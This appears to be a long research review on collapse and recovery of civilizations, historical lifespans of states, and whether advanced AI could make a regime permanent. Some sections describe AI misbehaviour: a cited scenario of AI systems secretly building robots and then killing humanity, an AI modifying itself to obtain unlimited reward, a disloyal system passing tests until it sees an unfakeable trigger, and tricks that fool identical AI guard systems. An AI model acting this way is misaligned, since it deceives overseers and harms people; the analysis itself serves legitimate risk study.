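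MacAskill worries most about fuel. Making steel, brick and cement takes enormous amounts of heat, and the first people to industrialize got much of it from coal near the surface, a great deal of which is now gone. According to A Happier World's summary, 80 million survivors without easy coal would find it extremely hard to industrialize because they would struggle at first to recreate renewable energy. Charcoal can replace coal for many purposes, but people have to grow the trees. Expensive energy might delay recovery, and it could also keep people poor for many generations if output grew more slowly than population, because each gain would go into feeding more people.

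However, survivors would inherit far more knowledge than any earlier society left behind. According to Rodriguez's draft, the world has 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to be hit in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper lasts for centuries. Written records matter because people often can't work out how a building was made by looking at it. The Pantheon survived, but for most of the time until the nineteenth century nobody could make concrete as the Romans had, whereas a book with the recipe would have let people relearn the method much sooner.

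People have thought about how humanity might recover from a global collapse since the first atomic bombs. According to Ord, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian after World War II to look into microfilming the most important printed works and burying copies in several places. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they feared news of it would cause a panic and partly because they expected libraries in small university towns to survive anyway.

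Skills such as surgery, welding and running a blast furnace can't be learned from books alone. They require practice with someone who already knows how, so in a small, scattered population a skill can disappear when its last good teacher dies. Rodriguez expects skills to be lost this way for a while after a collapse, until the population grows.

Luke Kemp argues that a collapse today would be much worse than the ancient ones. Regional empires used to fall while others carried on, but today's states belong to one connected economy. Rulers who are losing power tend to fight to keep it, and some now have nuclear weapons instead of swords. When an empire fell, its subjects could often return to farming or foraging, whereas most people today have specialized jobs and depend on global infrastructure. The dangers that could start a collapse are also larger. Kemp compares past climate shifts of about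 one degree in a single region with the prospect of about three degrees worldwide. On El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, he called AI "an accelerant" for arms races, surveillance and an economy that extracts wealth.

Kemp's argument is most convincing about the first few years after a collapse. Dependence and nuclear weapons would make the death toll much higher, as Rodriguez also expects, but neither would necessarily stop survivors from rebuilding over the next thousand years. Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, perhaps inevitably. If so, this fragility could return each time people rebuilt an industrial society, and they would have even less coal to rebuild with.

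### What if the cause doesn't end?

Droughts and epidemics eventually end, and they don't respond to people's efforts to recover. People who left the central Maya lowlands could build cities elsewhere without the drought changing in response. An AI that caused a global collapse could persist and resist recovery. The nearest historical parallel is conquest, as on Hispaniola.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government, a minority of humans sides with them, and a world war follows. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives under the systems' control. Meanwhile, the systems secretly build a fleet of robots that can run the economy without people. Nobody notices, because humans no longer have any power to investigate security matters. Once the systems no longer need humans,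 they kill everyone and use living things as raw material.

A historian writing between the war and the killing would probably have recorded a recovery, because the fighting was over and people were comfortable. But people had not regained control from the AI that caused the collapse.

The chance of recovery therefore has two parts:

P(recovery) = P(the cause ends) × P(people rebuild, once the cause has ended)

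A pandemic is almost certain to end. If survivors would then rebuild 95 percent of the time, the chance of recovery is about 95 percent. Now suppose the cause is a hostile AI system with only a 70 percent chance of ever stopping, and the survivors have the same skills, books and tools. The chance of recovery is then 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5 percent, so about a third of such collapses would be permanent.

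These inputs are all invented, but the example shows how much it can matter whether the cause ends. If AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a global collapse, the chance of a permanent one would be 0.5 percent in the first case and about 3.4 percent in the second. Better libraries and more coal could not close the gap, because 30 percent of the collapses would still be permanent even if survivors were certain to rebuild once the AI system stopped.

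The formula assumes that nobody can rebuild while the cause continues. That may be too strict, since an AI system might ignore people on a remote island or be unable to reach them. If survivors had a 10 percent chance of rebuilding while the cause continued, the chance of recovery would rise by 3 percentage points, to 69.5 percent.

The longer the AI system keeps running, the less likely recovery becomes, because tools rust, books rot and the people who remember how things worked die. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of stopping within ten years, after which people rebuild 95 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance of stopping only after two centuries, when the chance of rebuilding has fallen to 60 percent. The chance of recovery is then 59.5 percent, compared with 66.5 percent if the system had the full 70 percent chance of stopping within ten years.

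### What would make it stop?

People might shut the AI system down. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that someone would have to recognize the danger, find every component that matters, have the authority to act, and keep essential services running without the system. After a global collapse, people would have lost much of the communication and organization they needed to do this. Shutting the system down also wouldn't end the cause of the collapse if the system's earlier effects continued. For instance, an engineered disease it had released would keep spreading.

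The system might also break down by itself. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently supply. An AI system that wrecked the world's power stations and chip factories would destroy what it runs on. To keep running for centuries after a collapse, it would need robots to mine, generate power and make new chips, which is why the robot economy is so important in the *Taxonomy* scenario. Without one, a hostile system could do terrible damage and still be gone within decades. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance that the cause will end is therefore making a claim about industry and robots as well as the system's goals.

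An AI system could also prevent recovery through indifference rather than hostility, for example by putting solar panels on land the survivors needed to grow wheat.

A persistent AI system would also undermine Rodriguez's arithmetic about separate groups. If there is also a 5 percent chance that an AI system hunts down every group, the chance of extinction in her example rises from about 1 in 3,000 to just over 5 percent. Being spread out protects people from droughts and local epidemics, but much less from an AI system that can search the whole planet.

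Models of collapse can miss how an AI system that outlasts the collapse would affect recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates possible futures for civilization, some of which collapse and regrow before the year 3000. The model has separate settings for how deep a collapse goes, how long recovery takes to start and how much comes back. It treats AI misalignment separately from these settings, as one of several outside dangers that make up a fixed background risk. This is a sensible simplification for an asteroid impact, which is a brief event. An AI system that remained after the collapse would be part of the background risk, but it would also change how long recovery took and how far it got.

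Forecasters also have to be careful about what a low chance of recovery implies. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a safety measure can make the world safer while lowering the chance of recovering from a catastrophe if one happens. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance that AI-run infrastructure fails and causes a collapse, which people would recover from 95 percent of the time, and a 2 percent chance that a hostile AI system causes one, which they would recover from 30 percent of the time. The total risk of permanent collapse is 1.8 percent, and people would recover from 82 percent of collapses. If engineers halve the first risk by making the infrastructure more robust, the risk of permanent collapse falls to 1.6 percent, but people would recover from only 73 percent of collapses, because hostile AI would cause a larger share of them.

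### What if the AI stops and nobody can run the machines?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a collapse in which AI stops working, rather than one in which a hostile system persists. In this fully automated world, AI has replaced human-made machines with robot factories and specialized computers that people cannot operate or maintain, and people no longer understand new technology. The AI might stop working because it has modified itself to get unlimited reward without doing anything. People would then have to rebuild through their own physical and mental labor, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. The paper leaves open whether this would be an existential catastrophe.

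In this case the cause of the collapse has certainly ended, so recovery depends on whether survivors can rebuild, and past recoveries are a poor guide to that. Survivors of a nuclear war in 2026 could take apart a tractor to see how it works, but survivors of an automated world's collapse might find sealed machines that no human designed and technical records that no human had needed to read. If they had a 50 percent chance of rebuilding, half of such collapses would be permanent, compared with 33 percent in the hostile-system case.

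Recovery would depend largely on how recently people had handed over the work to AI. Ten years afterward, many retired farmers, electricians and doctors would still be alive, but after a hundred years there might be none. A society can reduce this risk before a collapse, for example by keeping some people in practice at running farms, hospitals and power stations without AI, and by keeping manuals that people can read. These measures would help after an ordinary failure but would do little against a hostile AI.

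### Could AI help people rebuild?

Some helpful AI systems might survive a collapse caused by AI. If a few people had used AI to attack power grids, for instance, other models might still run on ordinary computers powered by solar panels. They could teach survivors skills that are hard to learn from books. Someone repairing a water pump could describe what it was doing and ask what to try next, which isn't possible with a manual. In Rodriguez's terms, surviving AI would increase the value of the knowledge that people kept, and might greatly shorten the time to a second industrial revolution.

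AI would do less to improve the odds of recovery, at least where they are already good. If people would rebuild after a pandemic 95 percent of the time, AI could add at most 5 percentage points. It could add much more in the automated world, where the chance of rebuilding may be far lower, but the failure that stopped the main systems might also have stopped the AI tools that could help people rebuild.

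The help might not last long either. Survivors couldn't make new chips, since chip factories need purer materials and more precise machines than almost any other industry, so the tools would work only until their hardware failed. They would be most useful in the first decade or two, roughly Rodriguez's grace period, if people used them to record knowledge and train teachers.

Survivors would also need to know which systems they could trust. A model that gave wrong advice about medicine or water treatment could kill a community, and people without laboratories would have trouble checking the advice. If every surviving community relied on copies of one model, their fates would be less independent, because a single error could affect them all. People who had lived through an AI catastrophe might also refuse to use any AI, even systems that worked.

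### How far do the skeptics' findings justify optimism?

Collapse skeptics have shown that people, languages and farming knowledge often survive when states collapse, and the radiocarbon record suggests that populations usually recovered most of their losses. These findings support Rodriguez's expectation that many survivors would still know how to live off the land.

Their findings give less support to her largest multiplier, for institutions and values. Family life and religion lasted through many collapses, but she is counting on things like property rights, honest government, a dependable legal system and respect for the scientific method. Courts and governments often fell with the state. Scientific research hardly existed in the societies that archaeologists study, so there is no record of how well it survives a collapse.

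Many of the skeptics' best examples, such as the Maya and the Greenland Norse, also involve people who had somewhere else to go. In a worldwide collapse, moving would help only if some regions were much less damaged than others.

This kind of evidence can support a high chance of rebuilding, such as the 95 percent in the worked example, though with less confidence for a whole planet than for a region. It has very little bearing on the example's 70 percent chance that an AI system stops, because droughts and epidemics don't defend themselves. A forecaster would learn more about that chance from how long conquerors and dictators, who do defend themselves, have stayed in power.

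## How long have states, ideologies and hierarchies lasted?

According to Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, a Chinese emperor between 221 BC and 1911 had an even chance of remaining on the throne for ten years. Dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, and the office of emperor lasted more than 2,100 years. How long a tyranny lasts therefore depends on whether the word refers to a ruler, a dynasty or a system of rule. States are the easiest to study, because historians have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of them.

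### Lifespans and the hazard rate

The median premodern society lasted around 200 years, according to *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024). Estimates for empires are similar. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman found a mean of around 220 years for about 40 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found a mean of 298 years and a median of 210 for 168 empires. Luke Kemp's average for states in general is 326 years, as reported in *How societies evolved into fear-dominated goliaths*.

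Another measure of duration is how long an empire kept at least half of its largest territory. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in a 2024 book by Rein Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, finds that by this measure the biggest empires lasted about 180 years, and that this has not changed in five millennia. Arbesman took his data from Taagepera's older lists, which need some care. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) criticizes a scholar who wrote of a Median empire reaching the Indus in 600 BC, although specialists doubt how large that empire was or whether it existed.

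To get from lifespans to the odds of lasting a very long time, researchers use the hazard rate, the chance per year that something which has lasted until now comes to an end. The simplest case is a hazard rate that never changes. If the rate is k, the chance of surviving for t years is

S(t) = e^(−kt)

Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that a process with a constant rate k is memoryless, so a 500-year-old state is as likely to fall next year as a five-year-old one. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the states to end, is 0.693/k.

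A half-life of 200 years means a hazard of about 0.35 percent a year. A thousand years is five half-lives, so the chance of lasting that long is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. A million years is 5,000 half-lives, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10^1505. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a hazard 5,000 times lower than that of a typical state.

| Source of the lifespan | Typical lifespan | Chance of lasting 1,000 years, if the hazard is constant |
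|---|---|---|
| Schunck and colleagues, premodern societies | Median of 200 years | 3.1% |
| Arbesman, about 40 empires | Mean of 220 years | 1.1% |
| Ciliberti, 168 empires | Mean of 298 years | 3.5% |
| Kemp, states in general | Mean of 326 years | 4.7% |

Arbesman's mean of 220 years is higher than the 200-year median but implies a lower chance of survival, because a few very old states pull a mean upward. If the hazard is constant, that mean corresponds to a half-life of about 150 years.

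### Do states weaken with age?

Arbesman and Ciliberti both found that a constant hazard fits their data. Ciliberti's curve predicts that about six of the 168 empires would reach 1,000 years, and about five did. The curve fits the longest-lived empires less well. It predicts that probably none would reach 2,000 years, but two on the list are recorded as lasting roughly that long, the Pandyan dynasty of southern India and Elam in Iran.

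Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. They examined 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed level. The pattern also appeared in a second set of 291 societies from Seshat. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years. This difference explains why a few states have lasted for millennia while no human lives to 200.

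The difference matters for long lifespans. Suppose the hazard starts at zero, rises in a straight line for 200 years, and then stays flat, and that half of all states survive those 200 years. The half-life after that is 100 years, so a state's chance of reaching 1,000 is 1 in 512, compared with 1 in 32 under a constant hazard with a 200-year half-life. Real states face some risk from the start, so the true gap is probably smaller.

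The evidence for aging is weakened by how easy it is to miss short-lived states. One criterion for inclusion in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) was that a state's authority could function without relying on its ruler's charisma. That is a sensible definition, but it leaves out kingdoms that fell apart when their founder died. Omitting them makes young states look safer than they were, which could explain some of the apparent aging.

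The evidence against aging is not strong either. Ciliberti used a standard test to compare the data with a theoretical curve, but he had fitted the curve to the same data, which makes a good match more likely. He also notes that passing the test doesn't prove that the hazard is constant.

Researchers who believe that states age have proposed mechanisms, many of them similar to Tainter's theory. Schunck and colleagues simulated a society of 400 workers that appoints another administrator whenever energy runs short. At first each appointment raises output. Eventually too few workers remain, and the society collapses. It can avoid this if labor becomes more productive, or if people can move back and forth between the two roles, which lets the administration shrink.

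*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits one curve to the territory of fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. In the model, growth slows and then reverses because the burden of running the empire increases exponentially. For Britain, the fitted burden grew at 7 percent a year. The number of posts in the Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from about 1,000 around 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954.

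But the model can't show that empires must decline, because decline is built into the equation and all fourteen empires had already fallen. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses that they considered likely quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, when Brazil became independent. In Ciliberti's data, by contrast, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew, stayed at their full size and then ended abruptly, which he takes as a sign of rare outside shocks such as invasions.

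### Warning signs in the Pueblo record

Historians can rarely trace year by year how a society weakened. They can for the Pueblo farmers of the US Southwest, who built with timber, because tree rings show when each tree was cut. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, counted the trees cut each year from about AD 500 to 1300. Building boomed and then slumped five times, and after most of the slumps people changed where they lived, what their houses looked like and how they made pottery.

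The team looked for critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from a disturbance. Each year then resembles the one before it more closely, and the system's swings get larger. In four of the five cases, both the similarity between years and the size of the swings increased over the decades before the slump. The team then generated 1,000 random series with the same rhythms as each real one, and estimated that chance would produce such a run of increases about 4 times in 1,000.

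Drought alone doesn't explain these four slumps. Bad years for maize occurred in every period, and some of the worst passed without a collapse. In one case, building declined before the great drought of the mid-1100s began. Scheffer and colleagues suspect that shortages, inequality and violence made people less attached to the old way of life while it still appeared to be thriving, until a modest shock was enough to end it.

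In the fifth and most drastic case, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. The team found no steady loss of resilience beforehand. They attribute the departure to a severe climatic downturn and outside pressure, though the final period was too short for reliable statistics.

The method is still untested as a warning system. Scheffer and colleagues applied it only to periods they already knew had ended in a slump, and they picked the dates of the slumps by eye. Their results therefore can't show how often the same signs appear in societies that did not slump.

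### When the hazard rate is unknown

The 3 percent figure assumes that the hazard is known. That is reasonable for ordinary empires, since hundreds of their lifespans are on record. A new kind of regime has no such record, and Ord shows that uncertainty about the hazard raises the chance that a regime will last a very long time.

Suppose a regime's hazard is constant, but all anyone knows is that it lies somewhere between zero and twice the rate of a typical state, with every value equally likely. If K is the highest possible rate, the chance of lasting t years is the average over all the possible rates:

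S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

| What is known about the hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.35% a year | 3% | Effectively zero |
| Between 0 and 0.69% a year | 14% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Between 0.001% and 0.69% a year | 14% | 1 in 150 million |

The average hazard is about the same in all three rows, but the chance of lasting a million years is much higher in the second because it includes a small possibility that the regime is extremely stable. Ord describes this as learning by elimination, because each century that a regime survives is evidence that its hazard was low from the start, even if the regime hasn't become any stronger.

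The third row adds a minimum hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, perhaps from risks that no government can remove. This minimum barely affects the chance of lasting 1,000 years, but it makes lasting a million years about 20,000 times less likely. We can't tell from records of states that lasted two centuries whether such a minimum exists, so disputes about million-year regimes are mostly about how low the hazard can go.

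### Rulers come and go, but scripts and gods stay

Most of these lifespans end when one government replaces another, which may change little for the people they govern. In MOROS, a state can end through complete collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or just a change of dynasty after a coup. Kemp wants to separate these in a later version. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. If he had treated China like Rome, its entry could have been more than 2,000 years long.

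Institutions and practices often outlived the states that used them. From around the seventh century until 1905, with some interruptions, Chinese governments chose many officials by written examination, under Chinese, Mongol and Manchu dynasties. Cuneiform and Egyptian hieroglyphs were each in use for some 3,000 years (Verbrugghe 1995), and people worshipped the same gods for even longer, through conquest by Persians and Greeks. If writing systems had disappeared as often as states did, the chance of one lasting 3,000 years would have been about 1 in 33,000.

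Skeptics of collapse stress this kind of continuity. Anderson notes that after the destruction of Minoan Crete, its Mycenaean successors rebuilt the cities and kept much of the old way of life.

These examples exaggerate how durable culture is, because people remember the forms that lasted. *Empire Shapes, Languages, and Reigns* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) reports that, of the languages spoken in the earliest states and empires, only Chinese, Greek and Latin left descendants. Sumerian died out, as did Coptic, the last form of Egyptian. The islanders of Rapa Nui lost their script within a few years. A fair estimate of the hazard would need a list of religions, scripts and systems of rank that included those that died out, and nothing comparable to MOROS seems to exist for them.

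### Do harmful arrangements last as well?

The continuity that makes recovery from a collapse more likely can also preserve oppressive customs after a state falls, which should worry anyone who fears lock-in. Slavery outlived the Western Roman Empire. Caste distinctions in India changed considerably but outlasted both the Mughal and British empires.

Some hierarchies did end along with the state. The Maya lost their divine kings, and the Greeks never rebuilt the Mycenaean palace system.

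Centralization may explain the difference between the two groups. A palace system depends on one court, so an invasion or a revolt can destroy it. Thousands of households and villages keep slavery and caste going, so there is no single place to stop them. Among the AI scenarios, a world dictatorship looks more like the palace system, while prosperity without control looks more like slavery in this respect. Dependence on AI systems would be spread over many companies and ministries, and replacing a government would leave most of it in place.

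### How legal slavery ended

Slavery is the hardest test for the idea that old hierarchies endure. Mesopotamian laws from about 2100 BC set rules for slaves, and slavery outlasted nearly every state that practiced it. Yet it lost its legal standing everywhere in less than two centuries. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Britain passed its abolition act in 1833, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Brazil followed in 1888. Mauritania, usually counted as the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981.

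The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last when only its age is known. The chance that it will survive for at least another t years is its age divided by the sum of its age and t. In 1791 legal slavery was about 3,900 years old, so the rule gives it a 95 percent chance of lasting another 190 years. A forecaster who looked only at slavery's age would have been badly surprised by its abolition.

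One surprise doesn't refute a 95 percent forecast. But *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of the rule, argues that forecasters should use what they know beyond a thing's age, which is usually something. They know, for example, that a Broadway show has to survive its first reviews and, later, the departure of its star. An observer in 1791 could have known that Vermont and Pennsylvania had already passed laws against slavery and that a campaign against the slave trade was under way in Britain. China's examinations ended in 1905 and its monarchy in 1912, though both were far older than any dynasty. Very old institutions may be safe for millennia and then fail together when conditions change, and a model with a constant hazard can't represent this pattern.

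Abolition also left some of the hierarchy in place, so the legal institution and the social rank had different lifespans, just as a dynasty and an empire did. In the American South, forced convict labor and segregation laws preserved much of the old racial order for a century after emancipation. People are still forced to work in many countries where forced labor is a crime.

The historical record therefore gives more reason to fear long-lasting harm than permanent harm. State collapse also seldom ended slavery. Abolition usually came from governments strong enough to enforce it, under pressure from people who could make slavery hard to maintain. Rebels in Haiti defeated Napoleon's army when it tried to restore slavery. About 180,000 Black soldiers, many of whom had escaped from their owners, fought for the Union in the American Civil War, and the British navy stopped slave ships from other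 countries. To judge how soon a harmful arrangement will end, it is therefore more useful to ask who could challenge it, from inside or outside, than to count how often states fell. A world government would face no foreign navy, and if it ran on AI, it might not need its subjects' labor either.

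## Could AI make a regime permanent?

Every empire in Tainter's catalogue fell, and a regime with the same yearly chance of collapse as a typical state would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Such forecasts assume that the causes of past collapses will persist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove most of those causes, allowing an institution to pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

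They describe what people could build and say little about whether anyone will. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It doesn't have to be smarter than people.

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once uncertainty about its long-run state has shrunk sharply. Ord instead speaks of features that are almost impossible to change, without saying who is unable to change them. If a world dictator could hold free elections tomorrow but never will, Finnveden and colleagues would count the dictatorship as locked in, while it is unclear whether it meets Ord's definition.

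### Storing values without loss

A regime's founders can leave written instructions, but these won't settle every question that comes up later. The Bible, for example, doesn't mention organ transplants, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it about them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI system could discuss the founders' values with them at length, including many difficult cases, and later judge situations they never imagined. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, the founders could also leave copies of their own minds.

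A computer stores such a system as a very long string of digits, which error correction can protect. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and rewrite any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of changing between checks, which is far higher than the rate in real hardware.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong at a check |
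|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion |

With 15 copies and a check every year, the digit has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being lost over a million years. Computers can protect calculations similarly by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation with w steps then takes roughly w × log(w) steps, which is practical even for enormous calculations.

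The method works only if errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread its copies over several continents. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Keeping the institution loyal

Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers with goals of their own, such as money, status or safety. An institution could do without such people if AI systems did all the work it needed to survive. But engineers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

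Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of that problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Their values would only have to be close to the founders', since a ruler might prefer one imperfect handover to an endless series of them.

An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay that way. Error correction prevents accidental changes to its data, but learning new facts or arguments might still shift its values. Finnveden and colleagues propose several defenses. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. Systems that had learned less would supervise those that had learned more. If a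 line of argument kept corrupting the systems, the institution could forbid them to think about it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

They acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The testers would then have to supervise the system whenever such a signal appeared, or read its intentions from its internal computations. How readable those computations will be in future systems is uncertain.

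### Preventing disruption

The last step depends on the institution already having uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters would then be a minor problem. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

Human opponents would face AI surveillance. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably match a human brain in computing power, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, running one such system around the clock for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, nearly six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would be $7 trillion, about 6 percent of world output. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per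 decade. They also doubt that a regime would have to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

The whole argument depends on several conditions:

- Engineers learn to make human-level AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal.
- One institution, or an alliance of most of the world's major powers, gains uncontested dominance.
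- That institution wants to keep its dominance and pays for the necessary testing and surveillance.
- No alien civilization of comparable power turns up.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage and dominance than about loyalty, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are also more confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth than trillions of years in space, since a regime that stays on Earth can stop all change. They concede that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its own founders could not alter. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world, rather than politics to go on as before.

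They argue that past instability is weak evidence against their claim because AI might remove four things that have brought down or changed governments: foreign intervention, aging and succession, new technology, and internal rebellion. But something else could take the place of each one.

### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before its enemies destroyed it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. Future leaders who see freer and richer societies may lose faith in the system, but a regime that shuts out the outside world falls behind its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes Caplan's view that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because a successor loosened the system.

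A world government would have no foreign enemy and no freer neighbor. AI would contribute indirectly, by helping someone conquer or administer the whole world. The absence of foreign enemies might protect rulers less than the example of Nazi Germany suggests. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 whose exits he could classify. But these figures cover individual leaders, in a period when states rarely conquered one another, and they don't measure how often a foreign example persuaded a successor to reform.

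A regime with no foreign enemies could still end through splits among its rulers. Rome's own generals divided the empire into three states in the third century. A world government whose regions each controlled their own AI forces could break up in the same way. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until natural selection left only one.

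AI might also help rulers stay united. Svolik points out that dictators and their allies have no independent authority to enforce bargains between them, so violence is always the last resort. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI system that embodies a compromise and give it the power to enforce that compromise. This would work only if everyone could verify what the system would do.

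### Aging and succession

Death from old age limits tyranny less than one might expect. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg discusses what would happen if dictators stopped aging. He used records of political leaders to model how age affects their chance of losing power. Authoritarian leaders ruled for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that without aging they would rule only about four years longer, because most lose power to the dangerous people around them before old age becomes a problem.

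This estimate assumes that ending aging would leave the other dangers to a ruler unchanged. If AI also protected rulers from their own allies, the end of aging would matter much more. Suppose a ruler has a 6 percent chance per year of being overthrown by insiders and a 2 percent chance of dying. I made up these numbers to roughly match Sandberg's averages.

| Dangers that remain | Chance of losing power per year | Average rule |
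|---|---|---|
| Insiders and death | 8% | 12.5 years |
| Insiders only | 6% | 16.7 years |
| Death only | 2% | 50 years |
| Neither | 0% | No end |

Ending death alone adds about four years, and ending betrayal alone adds about 37. Ending both removes the limit, so Sandberg's estimate is a poor guide to a world in which AI ends both.

Averages also hide how secure some rulers are. Caplan thinks an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia, and Svolik gives some support for treating Stalin as a special case. He distinguishes rulers whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have become too strong for their allies to threaten. Established autocrats usually leave power for reasons other than removal by their allies, as Stalin did when he died of a stroke.

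A ruler's death in office also rarely leads to regime change, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die*. They studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit. Rulers who die in office have held power for 16 years on average, according to Good Authority, and their followers want to keep their privileges. Even highly personal dictatorships survive about 80 percent of such deaths, a researcher told Meduza (2023).

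Caplan's point holds despite these figures, because a regime can change while staying in power. The Communist Party kept control of the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, but Khrushchev ended the mass terror. That change of leader matters to someone who fears that a particular set of values will last forever.

If AI systems replaced mortal rulers, a regime would no longer face succession, but the systems' values might drift. Nobody has watched an AI system keep the same goals through decades of learning, so the evidence comes from humans, whose values change as they age, meet other people and hear new arguments. Copying a human ruler might not make a regime permanent either. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals are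 partly selfish, so each copy would want its own comfort and might turn against the others.

### New technology

Farming let people live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. In both cases, an invention changed which values could become dominant, and the older order could not stop it.

AI could remove this cause by bringing society to "technological maturity", the point at which people have invented every major technology. It could also give one regime such a large lead that no invention would let a weak group catch up. Or the regime could ban research. Japan almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. That is only one case, but it suggests that rulers find it easier to suppress a technology when they have no armed rivals.

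Technology would become more disruptive before any regime became permanent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A regime seeking permanence would have to survive that decade while its enemies had access to many of the same inventions.

A regime that relied on many copies of one AI system would also be vulnerable to faults that all the copies shared. Suppose a trick has a 1 percent chance of fooling any given guard system. The chance that it fools all of 1,000 guards is practically zero if they work in completely different ways, but 1 percent if they are identical. An attacker who could try 100 unrelated tricks on identical guards would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that fooled them all. The regime could use more varied systems, but then they might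 disagree about what the regime's values require.

Error correction doesn't remove a system's existing flaws, because it preserves them as faithfully as everything else. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about dominance concerns cybersecurity, since a hack of a centralized system might do worldwide damage that wouldn't be possible in a more divided world.

### Internal rebellion

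In Svolik's data, regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by force. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Even uprisings often succeed because soldiers stop obeying. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after the army refused to keep using force against protesters.

The ways dictators lose power change over time. Coups accounted for as much as half of dictators' ousters in the 1960s and 1970s, but their share has since fallen below 10 percent, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. The share ousted by revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. A regime that protects itself against one threat may therefore still fall to another.

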